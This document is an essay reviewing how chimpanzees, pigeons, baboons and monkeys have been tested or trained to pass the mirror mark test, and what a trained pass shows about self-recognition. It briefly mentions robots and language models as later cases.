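# Training animals and machines to pass self-recognition tests, and what a trained pass shows

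## The mark test and the question training raises

In the mark test, or mirror test, a researcher puts a mark on an animal's body where the animal can see it only in a mirror. The animal passes if it uses the mirror to touch or inspect the mark on itself. The psychologist Gordon Gallup devised the test for chimpanzees and published it in *Chimpanzees: Self-Recognition* (1970), a paper in *Science*. Chimpanzees and orangutans can pass, though not every individual does, and most children pass by about age two. Monkeys given only time in front of a mirror do not pass.

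Researchers have since tried to produce passes in subjects that do not pass on their own. They have trained pigeons and rhesus monkeys to respond to marks, built robots that respond to their own reflections, and trained language models to pick out text they wrote. Many psychologists read a pass by a chimpanzee as evidence that the animal is aware of itself. Whether a trained pass is evidence of the same thing, or of anything much, depends a good deal on what the original experiment established.

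### The 1970 experiment

Gallup put each of four wild-born, preadolescent chimpanzees alone in a small cage facing a full-length mirror, in an otherwise empty room. This account combines his own retelling in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (Gallup, 1977) with counts from *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons* (Epstein and Koerner, 1986), a hostile review whose first author had already trained pigeons to pass the mark test.

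The chimpanzees had 80 hours with the mirror over 10 days. At first they treated the reflection as a strange chimpanzee, bobbing and vocalising at it and threatening it. By the third day this social behaviour had dropped sharply, and they had begun to show what psychologists call self-directed behaviour. They used the mirror to groom parts of the body they could not see directly and to pick food from between their teeth, and they blew bubbles and made faces in front of it.

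After the tenth day Gallup anaesthetised each animal, took the mirror away, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear with a bright red dye. Observers watched the chimpanzees for 30 minutes after they woke and saw only one touch to a marked spot among all four. When Gallup returned the mirror for another 30 minutes, each chimpanzee touched its marks between 4 and 10 times. The animals also looked at the mirror about four times as long as they had in the preceding sessions. They touched the marked eyebrows more than twice as often as the ears, and some examined or sniffed their fingers afterwards, although the dye had already dried.

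For comparison, Gallup anaesthetised and marked two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. When they first saw one, they did not reach for the marks and behaved as if they were facing another chimpanzee. From this he concluded that the four successful animals had learned to recognise themselves during the 10 days. He also tested macaques: four stump-tailed and two rhesus monkeys after 168 hours with a mirror, and four cynomolgus monkeys after 250 hours. None of them showed self-directed behaviour or touched the marks. The macaques had at least twice as much mirror time as the successful chimpanzees, so too little exposure does not obviously explain their failure.

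### Why the marks had to be unseen, unfelt and unknown

A touch to the forehead is informative only if the animal can learn about the mark solely from the mirror. In *Mirror self-recognition*, a review of attempts to produce passes in monkeys and apes, Anderson and Gallup (2015) specify that the animal must not have seen the mark, felt it, or known that it was there.

Gallup marked the eyebrow and ear because an animal that can see a mark directly does not need the mirror to find it. An animal that can feel or smell a mark may also reach for it without a mirror, so several days earlier he had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure that it left no sensation or odour. He anaesthetised the chimpanzees before marking them because one that had watched someone paint its brow might reach there from memory. As a check on these precautions, the chimpanzees spent half an hour without the mirror.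 The four of them touched a mark only once in total, which suggests that the precautions worked.

The version for children is looser. The psychologist B. Amsterdam, who developed it independently and published it in 1972, had mothers smear rouge on the side of the infant's nose while the infant was awake. Epstein and Koerner object that a child can see the side of its own nose, and that these children could have noticed the rouge before looking in the mirror. Bard, Todd and colleagues write in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* that researchers who study animals and those who study children have followed different models ever since, so a pass in one literature is not automatically a pass in the other.

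Anderson and Gallup define "unknown" more strictly than Gallup's procedure required. In their view, a monkey that has spent weeks earning food by touching marks already knows about marks, even if it has never encountered the particular one on its face that day. Hardly any trained animal could pass under this definition, which favours critics of training. The definition may still be right, but it needs more justification than the original reason for anaesthetising the chimpanzees.

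The best-known objection to the untrained result also concerns the anaesthetic. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, pointed out that the session without the mirror always came before the session with it. Chimpanzees touch their faces often. If the anaesthetic was still wearing off during the first session, they would have touched their faces more in the second anyway, and some of those touches would have landed on the dye. She added that Gallup and his associates had published only group totals, so readers could not judge the effect in individual animals. The range of 4 to 10 touches partly answers that complaint for the 1970 experiment, because it means that no single chimpanzee produced the result. The figures she cited from other laboratories are harder to answer. Thirty chimpanzees that Povinelli and colleagues tested in 1993 averaged 2.5 touches without the mirror and 3.9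 with it, and in a study by Swartz and Evans only one of 11 chimpanzees touched its marks more when the mirror was there.

Heyes said she would be persuaded by an experiment that compared touches to the marked eyebrow and ear with touches to the unmarked ones, with and without a mirror. Povinelli and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 1997. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito report in *The Mirror Test* that the chimpanzees touched the marked features almost exclusively, and did so when they could see themselves. Interest peaked just after the mirror appeared and then faded, whereas an animal slowly recovering from anaesthesia should have touched its face increasingly often. This seems a good answer to the anaesthesia hypothesis, though the effect is smaller and less consistent than the four animals tested in 1970 would suggest.

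### Why the behaviour before the test matters

Gallup devised the mark test after he had watched the chimpanzees clean their teeth in the mirror and decided that they recognized themselves. He worried that colleagues would dismiss this as his own interpretation, so he added the marks to have something he could count. *The Mirror Test*, which Gallup co-wrote, still describes the test as a way to verify what the animals had already shown. Anderson and Gallup complain that many later investigators focus on whether an animal touches the mark and forget the self-inspection that gave the touch its meaning.

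The complaint is worth taking seriously because the experimenter decides in advance what a touch to the mark will look like and where on the body it will fall, and a response that can be specified in advance can be taught. Nobody specified the bubbles or the look inside the mouth, and one drilled habit can't easily explain why an animal does a dozen such things without reward.

Self-directed behaviour does not necessarily require a self-concept. Epstein and Koerner sketch how such behaviour could arise from ordinary learning. A chimpanzee that happens to be cleaning its teeth in front of a mirror will at some point look at the image while it works. Movements guided by the image dislodge more food, and because the animal feels the food come loose, it gradually learns to use the image to guide its hand. Heyes likewise holds that even if it were proven that an animal used a mirror to inspect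 its body, this would not imply a self-concept.

### Self-recognition, self-awareness and using a mirror

The literature often confuses self-recognition, self-awareness and instrumental mirror use. Self-recognition here means treating an image, a text or some other trace as one's own. The term refers only to behaviour and does not imply awareness. Self-awareness is the capacity to attend to or think about oneself, which self-recognition tests are supposed to reveal. Instrumental mirror use means using a reflection to locate an object, and an animal can be good at this without recognising itself.

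Monkeys are the standard example of animals that can use a mirror without recognising themselves in it. In 1928 the psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh described a macaque that saw a person make a threatening movement in a mirror and turned round to face the actual person, yet gave no sign of recognising her own reflection. Other researchers have taught rhesus monkeys to use mirrored cues to manipulate objects, and these monkeys also gave no sign of recognising themselves. Menzel and colleagues found a limit to the skill in 1985, when they tested whether chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys could find food behind a barrier by watching the reflection of their own hand. The chimpanzees did this easily, but the monkeys failed and threatened the hand in the mirror as it approached the food, as though it belonged to a rival.

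### From a result to a self-concept

Gallup drew different conclusions from the chimpanzees' success and the macaques' failure. In his 1970 paper, which Nautilus quotes in *What do animals see in a mirror*, he called the chimpanzees' success "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form". Suarez and Gallup (1981), in *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas*, described recognition of one's reflection as an objective test of self-awareness.

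The argument that passing shows a self-concept starts from the fact that the observer and the animal in the mirror are the same individual. To work out who is in the mirror, the observer must already have some sense of who it is, so an animal that works it out had a self-concept before it ever saw a mirror. Gallup said explicitly that the mirror does not create the concept and only gives the chimpanzee a new way to map what it already knows. On his account, the chimpanzees already had a self-concept and learned in those 10 days whose image they were seeing.

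The argument depends on its middle step, which critics reject. Epstein and Koerner think the self-concept is a redescription of the behaviour that people then offer as its cause, like explaining a liquid's slow movement by its viscosity. They attribute a pass to the animal's genes and learning history, and think the "self" adds nothing to that explanation.

Failing the test supports a weaker conclusion. Gallup suggested that monkeys do not recognise themselves because they lack a sufficiently well-integrated self-concept. But an animal might also fail because it does not care about marks, avoids looking a reflected face in the eye, or has not had long enough to learn. Gallup and others have examined such alternatives. Monkeys will touch a mark on the wrist or belly that they can see directly, so indifference to marks is a poor explanation. Mirrors angled to prevent eye contact do not produce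 self-directed behaviour. Still, ruling out these alternatives does not rule out others. Gallup himself allowed that self-awareness might come in degrees, and that some animals might have a sense of self too weak to pass the mirror test.

One can accept the conclusion drawn from passing the test and reject the one drawn from failing it. Training raises doubts about both, because an individual that used to fail, or whose species normally fails, passes after training.

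### What people mean by training

A spontaneous pass here means one that follows ordinary exposure to the mirror or the task, without training aimed at the test or its component skills. A trained pass follows such training. Epstein and Koerner object to this distinction, arguing that chimpanzees and children learn all the time without teachers and bring a much richer history to the mirror than any laboratory pigeon. Their objection is fair, and it is a reason to be specific about what each experimenter did.

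The mildest intervention is exposure to a mirror, without training. This was enough for Gallup's chimpanzees to recognise themselves. He later gave a young crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, and it still did not recognise itself.

Other experimenters have taught component skills. They might reward an animal for touching marks on parts of its body it can see, reward it separately for using a mirror to find objects, and then test whether it combines the two skills. Robert Epstein and colleagues described their 1981 pigeon experiment this way, but Gallup and his colleagues dispute the description.

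A more direct method is to reward the tested response, by giving the animal food when it touches a mark on its own face while looking in the mirror. Benhar, Carlton and Samuel tried to teach a baboon to recognise its reflection in the 1970s, using raisins as the reward, but failed. Later teams had more success with rhesus monkeys. When the test measures the same response that earned food in training, what a pass shows depends largely on transfer, meaning correct performance without reward in a situation that differs from the trained one.

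Researchers can intervene more deeply with machines than with animals. An engineer can design a robot around the task. A language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of writing, cannot usefully be tested before training, so the relevant distinction is between training it to recognise its own text and training it for other purposes. Researchers usually do the former by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on examples of a chosen task.

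A pass that follows any of the targeted kinds of training is open to four readings:

- Training creates the capacity, so that the subject can now recognise itself and could not before.
- Training uncovers the capacity, which the subject already had and had no occasion, motive or means to show.
- Training imitates the capacity, so that the subject produces the right response by a different route from the one that spontaneous passers take.
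- Training shows that the test measures something else, such as skill with mirrors, and that even a spontaneous pass is weak evidence of self-awareness.

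## Teaching pigeons the component skills

A pigeon left alone with a mirror does not use it to look at its own body. But in 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner reported in *Science* that three pigeons had passed a form of the mark test after about ten days of training. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of his time, held that psychologists should explain behaviour by an organism's genes and its history of rewards, not by inner entities such as a self-concept. He thought using the mirror test to speculate about animal minds was bad science, according to *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness* in Nautilus.

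Epstein, Lanza and Skinner suspected that a chimpanzee passes the mirror test by combining two ordinary skills, touching marks on its own body and using a mirror to find things, so they taught pigeons each skill separately.

### Ten days of training

The pigeons learned to peck dots on their bodies with no mirror in the chamber. The experimenters stuck blue dots, one at a time, on nearly every part of the body that the bird could see, and fed it for pecking them. According to Epstein and Koerner, the food came on a rich variable-ratio schedule, which means often but after an unpredictable number of pecks. Animals on such a schedule tend to keep responding long after the food stops. By the end of the training, each pigeon would readily scan its body, find a dot and peck it.

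The experimenters taught mirror use in steps. They put a mirror in the chamber, stuck the dots on the walls and floor, and rewarded pecks at them. Next they flashed each dot briefly, so the bird had to peck the place where the dot had been. Finally they flashed a dot only while the pigeon was facing the mirror, and fed the bird when it turned and pecked the right spot. They never put a dot on the pigeon's body during these lessons. Epstein (1981), in *On Pigeons and People*, puts the whole programme at 10 to 15 hours, far less than Gallup's chimpanzees spent with a mirror.

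For the test, the experimenters stuck a blue dot on the pigeon's breast and hung a white bib around its neck. When the bird stood fully upright, the dot was just below the bib and visible in the mirror. If the bird bent its head even slightly towards the dot, the bib dropped and covered the dot.

Each pigeon first spent three minutes with the mirror covered. Three observers, scoring videotapes independently, saw no pecks at the dot during this period, though Epstein (1984), in *Simulation Research in the Analysis of Behavior*, reports "few or no" pecks. When the experimenters uncovered the mirror, each bird walked up to it and within a few seconds began to bob and peck towards the part of the bib over the dot. The observers counted 29 of these movements from the three birds within three minutes, and the last bird continued for more than six minutes. The pigeons received no food during the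 test, and none of them pecked the places on the walls and floor where dots had appeared in training.

As a further control, the experimenters put the bib on one pigeon without a dot and watched it for five minutes with the mirror covered and five with it uncovered. The pigeon did not peck towards its breast, so the bib and the sudden appearance of a mirror were not enough to cause such pecking.

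Epstein and Koerner point out that the pigeons responded at more than ten times the rate of Gallup's chimpanzees. The comparison is not very informative, because the pigeons had spent days earning food by pecking blue dots, while the chimpanzees had never been rewarded for touching red dye.

The experimenters had trained the birds to peck blue dots and to go from a dot's reflection to its real location. They had not trained any bird to use the mirror to find a dot on its own body, and no bird had worn a dot while a mirror was available. The test therefore involved some transfer, but only a little, because the target, the response and the food that the bird had reason to expect were the same as in training, and only the location was new.

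Epstein and Koerner describe tests with the dot only on the breast, so the results don't show whether the pigeons would have pecked at a dot in another hidden spot. They describe only one bird in the control without a dot, and no bird that had learned just one of the two skills. The experiment therefore shows that the two skills together were enough for these pigeons, but not that both were necessary.

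### The case for two skills

Epstein explains a pass in terms of repertoires, the behaviourist term for sets of things an animal has learned to do. The pigeon had one repertoire for pecking dots on its body and another for locating dots by mirror. A reflected dot on its own breast prompted both at once, and the two merged. Epstein and Koerner argue that chimpanzees and children also have both repertoires before anyone tests them, since they readily touch spots on their bodies and have learned how mirrors work. If that is enough to explain the pass, there is no need to assume a self-concept.

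Some support for this comes from other experiments in the same series, which Epstein and Skinner called the Columban simulations after the pigeon's Latin name. In one of them, which Epstein also describes, two pigeons called Jack and Jill each learned both halves of a signalling task, choosing a letter to match a hidden colour and choosing a colour to match a letter. The experimenters then left each bird alone with access to both control panels. Within about 20 minutes, and without further teaching, it was lighting up the letter for the hidden colour, walking across the chamber, looking back at the letter and pecking the matching colour. The birds stopped using the letters when the experimenters removed the curtain that hid the colour, and resumed when they put it back. Separately trained skills can evidently combine into new and useful behaviour in a pigeon, so it is plausible that they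 could also combine in front of the mirror.

Epstein and Koerner answer the objection that only the pigeons had training by repeating that chimpanzees and children learn without teachers. They add that the pigeons had one disadvantage, because before the test they had never used a mirror to find anything on their bodies, whereas successful chimpanzees and children apparently had. On their account, food only strengthened something you learn from a mirror anyway, which is that a certain movement brings you into contact with the thing you see reflected.

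The pigeon experiment does not explain why chimpanzees learn this unaided and monkeys and pigeons do not. Epstein and Koerner think that chimpanzees and children are unusually sensitive to the consequences of their actions. In other species, threats towards the "stranger" in the mirror may never subside enough for other behavior to develop. Monkeys may also move too fast to notice how the image corresponds to their movements. These suggestions are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. Epstein and Koerner concede that something separates apes from monkeys here, so the dispute is over whether to call it a self-concept or a talent for learning about mirrors.

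### Gallup's reply, and what pigeons can prove about apes

Gallup replied in 1982 that the pigeons had produced only an operant analogue of self-recognition. An operant is a behaviour that an animal repeats because of its past consequences, such as getting food. On this view, the pigeons' pecks resemble the chimpanzees' touches but have a different cause.

Epstein had his own standard for judging this sort of complaint. He wrote that in a good simulation, the behaviour must look right and occur for roughly the same reasons as the original. If tugging a pigeon's tail feather made it peck at its breast, and somebody had been tugging feathers during the mirror test, he would throw out the result. He thought his birds met the standard, because they pecked after seeing a dot in the mirror and after learning to peck dots on themselves.

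This seems to me only half right if the standard is applied strictly, since past rewards were not the chimpanzees' reason for touching the dye. Some of them inspected their fingers afterwards, which suggests that they wanted to know what was on their faces. How much this matters depends on which part of the performance is supposed to reveal a self-concept. The pigeons did get from a reflected mark to the right place on their bodies, but training supplied their interest in the mark by giving them a reason to expect food.

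Unlike the chimpanzees, the pigeons had never used a mirror on their own bodies, which Epstein and Koerner count in the pigeons' favour. But Gallup would say that a chimpanzee using a mirror to clean its teeth has already recognised itself. So the "repertoire" that Epstein credits to chimpanzees before the test includes what Gallup wants to explain, and the pigeon experiment can't settle which description of it is better.

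Epstein called a successful simulation a "plausibility proof". He compared his pigeon experiment to the work of Stanley Miller and Harold Urey, who simulated conditions on the early Earth and obtained some of the chemical precursors of life. Their work showed only that life could have begun this way. A direct test of where children's mirror behaviour comes from would require raising children from birth under controlled conditions, so pigeons served as a substitute. Epstein and Koerner say it would be folly to assume that a history responsible for a pigeon's behaviour must also be responsible for a chimpanzee's or a child's.

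If pigeons lack a self-concept, their success shows that an animal does not need one to find a mark on its body using a mirror. Hardly anyone in this dispute thought pigeons had one. The *Science* paper, quoted in Nautilus, told readers not to credit the result to "a pigeon's 'self-awareness'". Epstein and Koerner suggest, a little mischievously, that people reject the idea partly because it is awkward to see oneself in a foot-high, armless creature with feathers. Their better reason is that the pigeons had acquired only one of the many behaviours that lead people to speak of a self.

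Showing that apes do pass this way, and not just that they could, requires evidence from apes rather than more pigeons. Epstein and Koerner said their explanation would lose credibility if a chimpanzee or child that lacked one of the two repertoires passed anyway. They also predicted that close study of videotapes would show chimpanzees gradually learning to guide their hands by the image.

### Which laboratories got the same result

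The replication record is mixed and poorly documented. Gallup cited a 1982 conference paper by Gelhard, Wohlman and Thompson as a failure to replicate. According to Epstein and Koerner, the three had great difficulty training their two pigeons for the test and gave up on one after nearly a year. Failing to teach a pigeon the component skills is little evidence of how it would behave after learning them. Roger Thompson, one of the three, told Epstein in 1983 that he had "no doubt" the original experiment had produced the reported result.

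C. D. Cheney of Utah State University ran a replication in 1984 with four pigeons, and all four passed. He remarked that his trainers had only modest experience and took this as a sign that the effect was robust. But the report of it that Epstein and Koerner cite is an unpublished manuscript, so the result has carried less weight than it otherwise would.

Thompson kept working on the problem with Contie. *Sneaking a peek* (Ünver, Garland and colleagues, 2017) lists Thompson and Contie's reports of 1986 and 1994, along with the 1982 paper, as failures to replicate. The 1994 report is a book chapter, *Further reflections on mirror-usage by pigeons: Lessons from Winnie-the-Pooh and Pinocchio too*. Thompson was an investigator in all three studies. This does not make the failures wrong, but they are not independent, and a difference in one laboratory's methods could account for all of them.

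In the most recent attempt, reported in *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (Uchino and Watanabe, 2014), two pigeons passed the mark test after extensive training in pecking their own bodies and in using a mirror. Uchino and Watanabe say it was crucial, besides the amount of training, that both skills used pecking and were rewarded with food. The idea is that two habits combine more easily when they share a movement and a reward.

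That could explain why some laboratories succeeded and others did not, but two birds with the same training cannot confirm it. Confirming it would take other birds that learned, for example, to peck dots on their bodies for food and to find objects by mirror for water. If the explanation is correct, a pass would also show less about the bird, because the more the two habits have in common with each other and with the test, the less the bird has to work out for itself. Uchino and Watanabe nonetheless conclude that pigeons display mirror self-recognition after suitable training, a much bolder reading than Skinner and his colleagues gave the same kind of result.

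The two-skill explanation also risks being circular. If every pass counts as evidence for it and every failure is put down to inadequate training, no result could count against it. Researchers can avoid this by measuring each skill before the test and reporting the failures of birds that had clearly mastered both. Nine pigeons in three laboratories have now passed, so the effect is hard to dismiss as a fluke, but it is still uncertain how reliably a well-trained bird passes.

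### Whether the pigeons needed the mirror

A more basic doubt is whether pigeons that appear to use a mirror really do. Their eyes sit on the sides of the head and give them a horizontal field of view of 220 degrees, according to Ünver and colleagues, so a pigeon facing a mirror can see much of what lies beside it without using the mirror.

Ünver and colleagues tested six pigeons with no previous experience of mirrors. Each waited in a holding box from which it could look into an arena with angled mirrors in the far corners. Small boxes in front of the mirrors opened only towards the glass, so a waiting bird could see the corn and peas inside only by reflection. In the first phase, the pigeons found the food in 56 of 60 trials. Early on, most of them walked to the mirror and then turned round to the box, but later they tended to go straight to the food. When the experimenters moved the food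 to boxes nearer the mirrors, five of the six birds found it every time. The pigeons did not approach the mirrors when the boxes were empty. These results looked like clear evidence of instrumental mirror use.

The experimenters then covered the eye that would face the open side of the box as the bird approached. Three of the six pigeons never found the food again, and appeared to try to walk through the mirror to reach it. The other three still succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, so the experimenters filmed each of them from above in four more. Pigeons hold their heads still for an instant between steps, and from each pause the experimenters could work out whether the bird could see the grain directly, in the mirror, or both. In all 12 filmed trials, the bird pecked only after a pause in which it could see the grain directly.

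Ünver and colleagues conclude that the pigeons had been finding the food with their peripheral vision. The head-angle analysis is weaker support for this than it first appears, because even a pigeon that used the mirror would have to come round to the open side of the box to peck, and would then see the food directly. The birds that tried to walk into the glass are better evidence. They could see the reflection clearly and treated it as the food's location, which no animal that understood the mirror would do. At the very least, these untrained pigeons were much worse at using mirrors than the first two phases suggested.

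Ünver and colleagues say that both the 1981 experiment and Uchino and Watanabe's may need re-examination on these grounds. The objection has some force for the bib test, but less than for hidden food. That a pigeon can see 220 degrees around it doesn't establish whether it can see its own breast under a bib. If the pigeons had been able to see the dot directly, they should have pecked it while the mirror was covered, but they rarely or never did.

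The same three minutes also help show whether the birds could feel the dot. Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014), in *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, put stickers on the throats of nine jackdaws and found that the birds went for them about as often in front of a piece of cardboard as in front of a mirror. They suspect that the birds felt the stickers on their sensitive throat feathers. Epstein's pigeons, in contrast, pecked when the mirror was present.

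The controls do not rule out the possibility that the pigeons saw the dot directly. When the mirror is uncovered, a pigeon walks up to it and may stand taller or crane its neck, which could bring the dot into view. The birds had no reason to adopt that posture in the covered-mirror control, and the bird that wore a bib without a dot had no dot to see. Epstein and Koerner do not describe a control that would test for this, such as leaving the dot in place and tilting the mirror so that it reflected the bird's head but not its breast.

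I think the objection has more force against the training than against the test. Epstein and Koerner maintain that a pigeon could earn food in the mirror lessons only by learning how reflected places correspond to real ones. That is true if the dots flashed outside the bird's direct view, as they probably did if they were on the wall behind the pigeons, where Nautilus places them. But a dot on a side wall or on the floor nearby could have fallen within the bird's 220-degree field of view, allowing it to earn food without using the mirror. If the pigeons had not learned to use a mirror, Epstein's explanation would lose one of its two skills, and the 29 pecks under the bib would need a different explanation.

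### How pigeons treat their reflection without such training

Pigeons without this training still seem to notice that a reflection differs from an ordinary pigeon. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons*, Wittek, Matsui and colleagues (2021) let eight birds approach a food bowl beside a plain wall, a mirror, or a clear panel with an unfamiliar pigeon feeding on the other side. Each bird had six ten-minute sessions in each condition.

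The pigeons moved about more when they faced the stranger than when they faced the mirror, and they turned their bodies more towards the stranger. They also preened more in front of the stranger (359 bouts) than in front of the mirror (249) or the wall (246). Birds often preen under stress, and Wittek and colleagues take the extra preening as a sign that the pigeons saw the stranger as a competitor for food. Counts of how often an animal attends to its own body in front of a mirror may therefore include acts that have nothing to do with the image. In the first session, the pigeons were also slower to reach the bowl by the mirror than the one by the wall, which the researchers read as hesitation, but over all six sessions the differences in speed fell just short of statistical significance.

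Wittek and colleagues propose that self-recognition requires at least two abilities. An animal must detect that the image moves exactly when it does, then work out that the image is itself. They suggest that pigeons have the first ability but not the second, which would put them between animals that pass the test and animals that mistake their reflection for a stranger.

Wittek and colleagues' own experiment, however, does not isolate the effect of matching movement, because the reflection may have been more familiar than the stranger. The birds had spent an hour a day with a mirror for the previous five days but had not been introduced to the stranger. A 2008 experiment by Toda and Watanabe, which Wittek and colleagues cite, gives better evidence that pigeons are sensitive to movement. Pigeons learned to tell live video of themselves from recordings made in an earlier session, which showed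 the same bird and differed only in the timing of its movements.

Epstein's training did not depend on this sensitivity, because a pigeon could earn food by learning which reflected spot corresponded to which place on the wall, even if it did not notice that the bird in the mirror moved whenever it did.

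## Training monkeys in front of a mirror

Epstein's explanation of a pass does not easily account for macaques, which seem to have both skills he taught his pigeons but do not use a mirror to find a mark on their own faces. Either monkeys lack something that chimpanzees have, as Gallup believes, or their skill with mirrors is too crude to guide a hand to the face.

A laboratory in Shanghai trained rhesus monkeys to pass a mirror self-recognition test in 2015, and again in 2017 using a different method. It also reported that the trained monkeys then used mirrors to inspect their own bodies, which nobody had taught them to do. Gallup regards that kind of self-inspection as the main evidence that chimpanzees recognise themselves, so these monkeys challenge his position more seriously than the pigeons did.

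### Monkeys without training

More time with a mirror doesn't seem to help. Besides the macaque he tested after 2,400 hours, Gallup raised two others with a mirror for 15 years, according to Scientific American's *Monkeys Seem to Recognize Their Reflections*. When they saw his reflection as he walked into the room, they turned to confront him, but he found them "oblivious" to the source of their own reflections.

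Monkeys also never quite stop treating the reflection as another animal. Anderson and Gallup (2011), in *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, describe rhesus monkeys that had lived with a mirror for years and mostly ignored it. When experimenters moved the mirror, for example to the other side of the cage, the monkeys briefly resumed vigorous social behaviour. Five years later, the experimenters turned the mirror away from two of the monkeys for several days. When they turned it back, both monkeys reacted aggressively, as if to strangers.

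Most mirror studies involve fewer than ten animals, all captive. In *Wild recognition*, Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025) tested many more, fixing mirrors near water points that two troops of wild chacma baboons visited in Namibia. Instead of painting marks on the baboons, they shone a harmless laser pointer at them from 5 to 10 metres away. When the spot was in plain view on a hand or foot, the baboons touched it at least once in 64.2% of 123 tests. When it was on the cheek or ear of a baboon that was looking in the mirror, the baboon touched it in only one of 135 tests, on 51 animals. With the spot in the same places and no mirror, baboons touched it in one of 103 tests.

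Lack of interest in the spots therefore can't explain the failure, but lack of practice might. Before a mirror test, the baboons had spent a median of 15 minutes in front of a mirror, and none had spent more than 200 minutes, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees had spent 80 hours. A camera covered only one of the two mirrors, so the baboons' true figures may be somewhat higher. Ahmad and colleagues also did not check whether a baboon could see the spot on its fur from every angle in the mirror. Their results are good evidence that wild baboons do not pass after brief exposure to mirrors, but weaker evidence about what a baboon could learn.

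Some experimenters have tried to help monkeys pass the test by teaching them part of what it requires. Anderson and Gallup describe one study in which experimenters trained capuchin monkeys to touch marks on their own bodies. The marks were on parts the monkeys could see, to give them practice in matching their marked bodies to the reflection. When the marks were only on their faces, the capuchins did not use the mirror to reach them, so learning to touch marks was not enough for them, even with some experience of mirrors. The study comes close to supplying a control that the pigeon experiment lacked, an animal taught only one of the two skills.

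Making the mark more attractive has not helped either. In another study, experimenters put chocolate-flavoured cream on marmosets' heads. None of them used the mirror to find the cream, and, as Anderson and Gallup recount in their 2015 review, some tried to lick its reflection.

In 1995 Marc Hauser and colleagues made the first well-publicised claim that a monkey had passed. They dyed the white crests of cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, and reported that five tamarins touched the dyed hair 13 times in total. Anderson and Gallup doubted the result because the report gave too little information about whether different observers agreed on what they saw, and about whether the tamarins also touched their crests when there was no mirror. The experimenters had also ended each test at the first touch, so nobody could see whether a tamarin would go on investigating its hair. In 2001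 Hauser's own laboratory tried to repeat the result and failed. A monkey can easily touch the top of its head by accident, so 13 touches were weak evidence without a count from sessions with no mirror.

### Monkeys with head implants

In *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010) concluded that their monkeys recognised themselves even though they failed the mark test. The monkeys were males from brain-recording experiments, and each had a block of blue acrylic, several centimetres across, screwed to his skull. All had lived with small mirrors for most of their lives.

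Rajala and colleagues noticed that two of the monkeys looked into the mirror while they groomed the skin around the implant. One monkey would angle the mirror with one hand and groom with the other, then smell, lick or look at his fingers. When the researchers gave both monkeys the standard mark test, neither touched the dye. One of their films shows a monkey reaching for the mirror and grooming around his implant without touching the green test mark on his cheek.

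They then filmed five monkeys in five one-hour sessions with the mirror uncovered and five with it covered in black plastic. The monkeys touched the implant area or their genitals nearly ten times as often when the mirror was uncovered. In further sessions with a mirror large enough to show the whole body, some monkeys looked behind it at first, but their social behaviour towards it faded within the first hour. All five used mirrors to look at parts of their bodies they could not see directly, and some hung upside down to get a better view. Rajala and colleagues left out a sixth monkey with an implant because it ignored the mirror, so the behaviour was a little less general than the results from these five suggest.

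The researchers propose that the implant acted as a "super mark". On this view, rhesus monkeys can recognise themselves but ordinarily avoid looking a reflected face in the eye, or have no reason to look, and a large block on the head gives them enough reason while a small patch of dye does not. The researchers had not seen monkeys without implants use the mirrors in this way, and two monkeys they watched the day after surgery tried to pull the posts off their heads while looking in the mirror.

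Anderson and Gallup replied in 2011 that a monkey can surely feel a block of acrylic on its head, so it doesn't need a mirror to know the block is there. They also complained that nobody had reported how often the monkeys touched the block while looking elsewhere. This omission weakens the result because Rajala and colleagues counted touches to unseen parts of the body made while the monkey was looking at the mirror, or at the plastic that covered it. The monkeys looked at the small mirror about three and a half times as often as at the plastic, so a monkey that touched its block at a constant rate would have been looking at the mirror for more of those touches. That could explain a good part of the tenfold difference, though probably not all of it.

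The genital inspection is harder to explain this way. One monkey went without his implant for a time because of a threatened infection. He kept using the mirror, but instead of grooming his head, he turned his back to the mirror, looked over his shoulder and pushed his genitals forward into view. He was at least matching what he saw to a part of his own body.

By Gallup's own ranking, these monkeys had roughly the more important half of the evidence but lacked the check on it. Christopher Coe, director of the Harlow Primate Laboratory at Rajala's university, took a middle position in The Scientist's *Are monkeys self-aware?*. He thought the study indicated that rhesus monkeys can acquire the ability "in the right setting and with the right tools". The Shanghai laboratory set out to show roughly the same thing, with tools it chose more deliberately.

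### Training with an irritating laser

Liangtang Chang, Neng Gong and colleagues at the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai published their first experiment in *Current Biology* in January 2015. They suspected that monkeys fail the mirror test because the animals do not link what they see in a mirror with what they feel on their skin, so the researchers tried to teach that link directly.

In the Institute of Neuroscience's *Monkeys Can Learn to See Themselves in the Mirror* (2015), researchers sat each monkey in a chair in front of a mirror, fixed its head in place, and shone a red laser at its face. The paper describes the beam as mildly irritating to the skin, while Scientific American calls it painful. The monkey could feel the spot on its face and see it in the mirror, and it got food when it touched the place. After many repetitions, the monkey would be able to tell from a spot's position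 in the mirror where on its face to reach.

The training took two to five weeks, depending on the monkey. The monkeys eventually touched the spot up to 95% of the time, and they kept doing so after the experimenters removed the heat or the food, according to a commentary on the laboratory's work (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2017, *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys*).

The experimenters then changed the mark. They used a weak light that the monkey could not feel and could locate only in the mirror, and an odourless dye, as in the standard mark test. The monkeys touched both. The experimenters also replaced the mirror with a screen that showed a live, mirror-like video of the monkey, and added a mark to the picture. The monkeys reached for the corresponding place on their own faces, although there was nothing there.

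Back in their home cages, five of the seven trained monkeys showed self-directed behaviour in front of a mirror. They touched a mark on the face or ear and then looked at or smelled their fingers, and they used the mirror to explore body parts they normally could not see. Four untrained monkeys of similar age, which had also had time to get used to a mirror, passed none of the mark tests and showed no such behaviour. Scientific American reports that the five monkeys passed a mark test, but five is the number that showed self-directed behaviour in the home cage.

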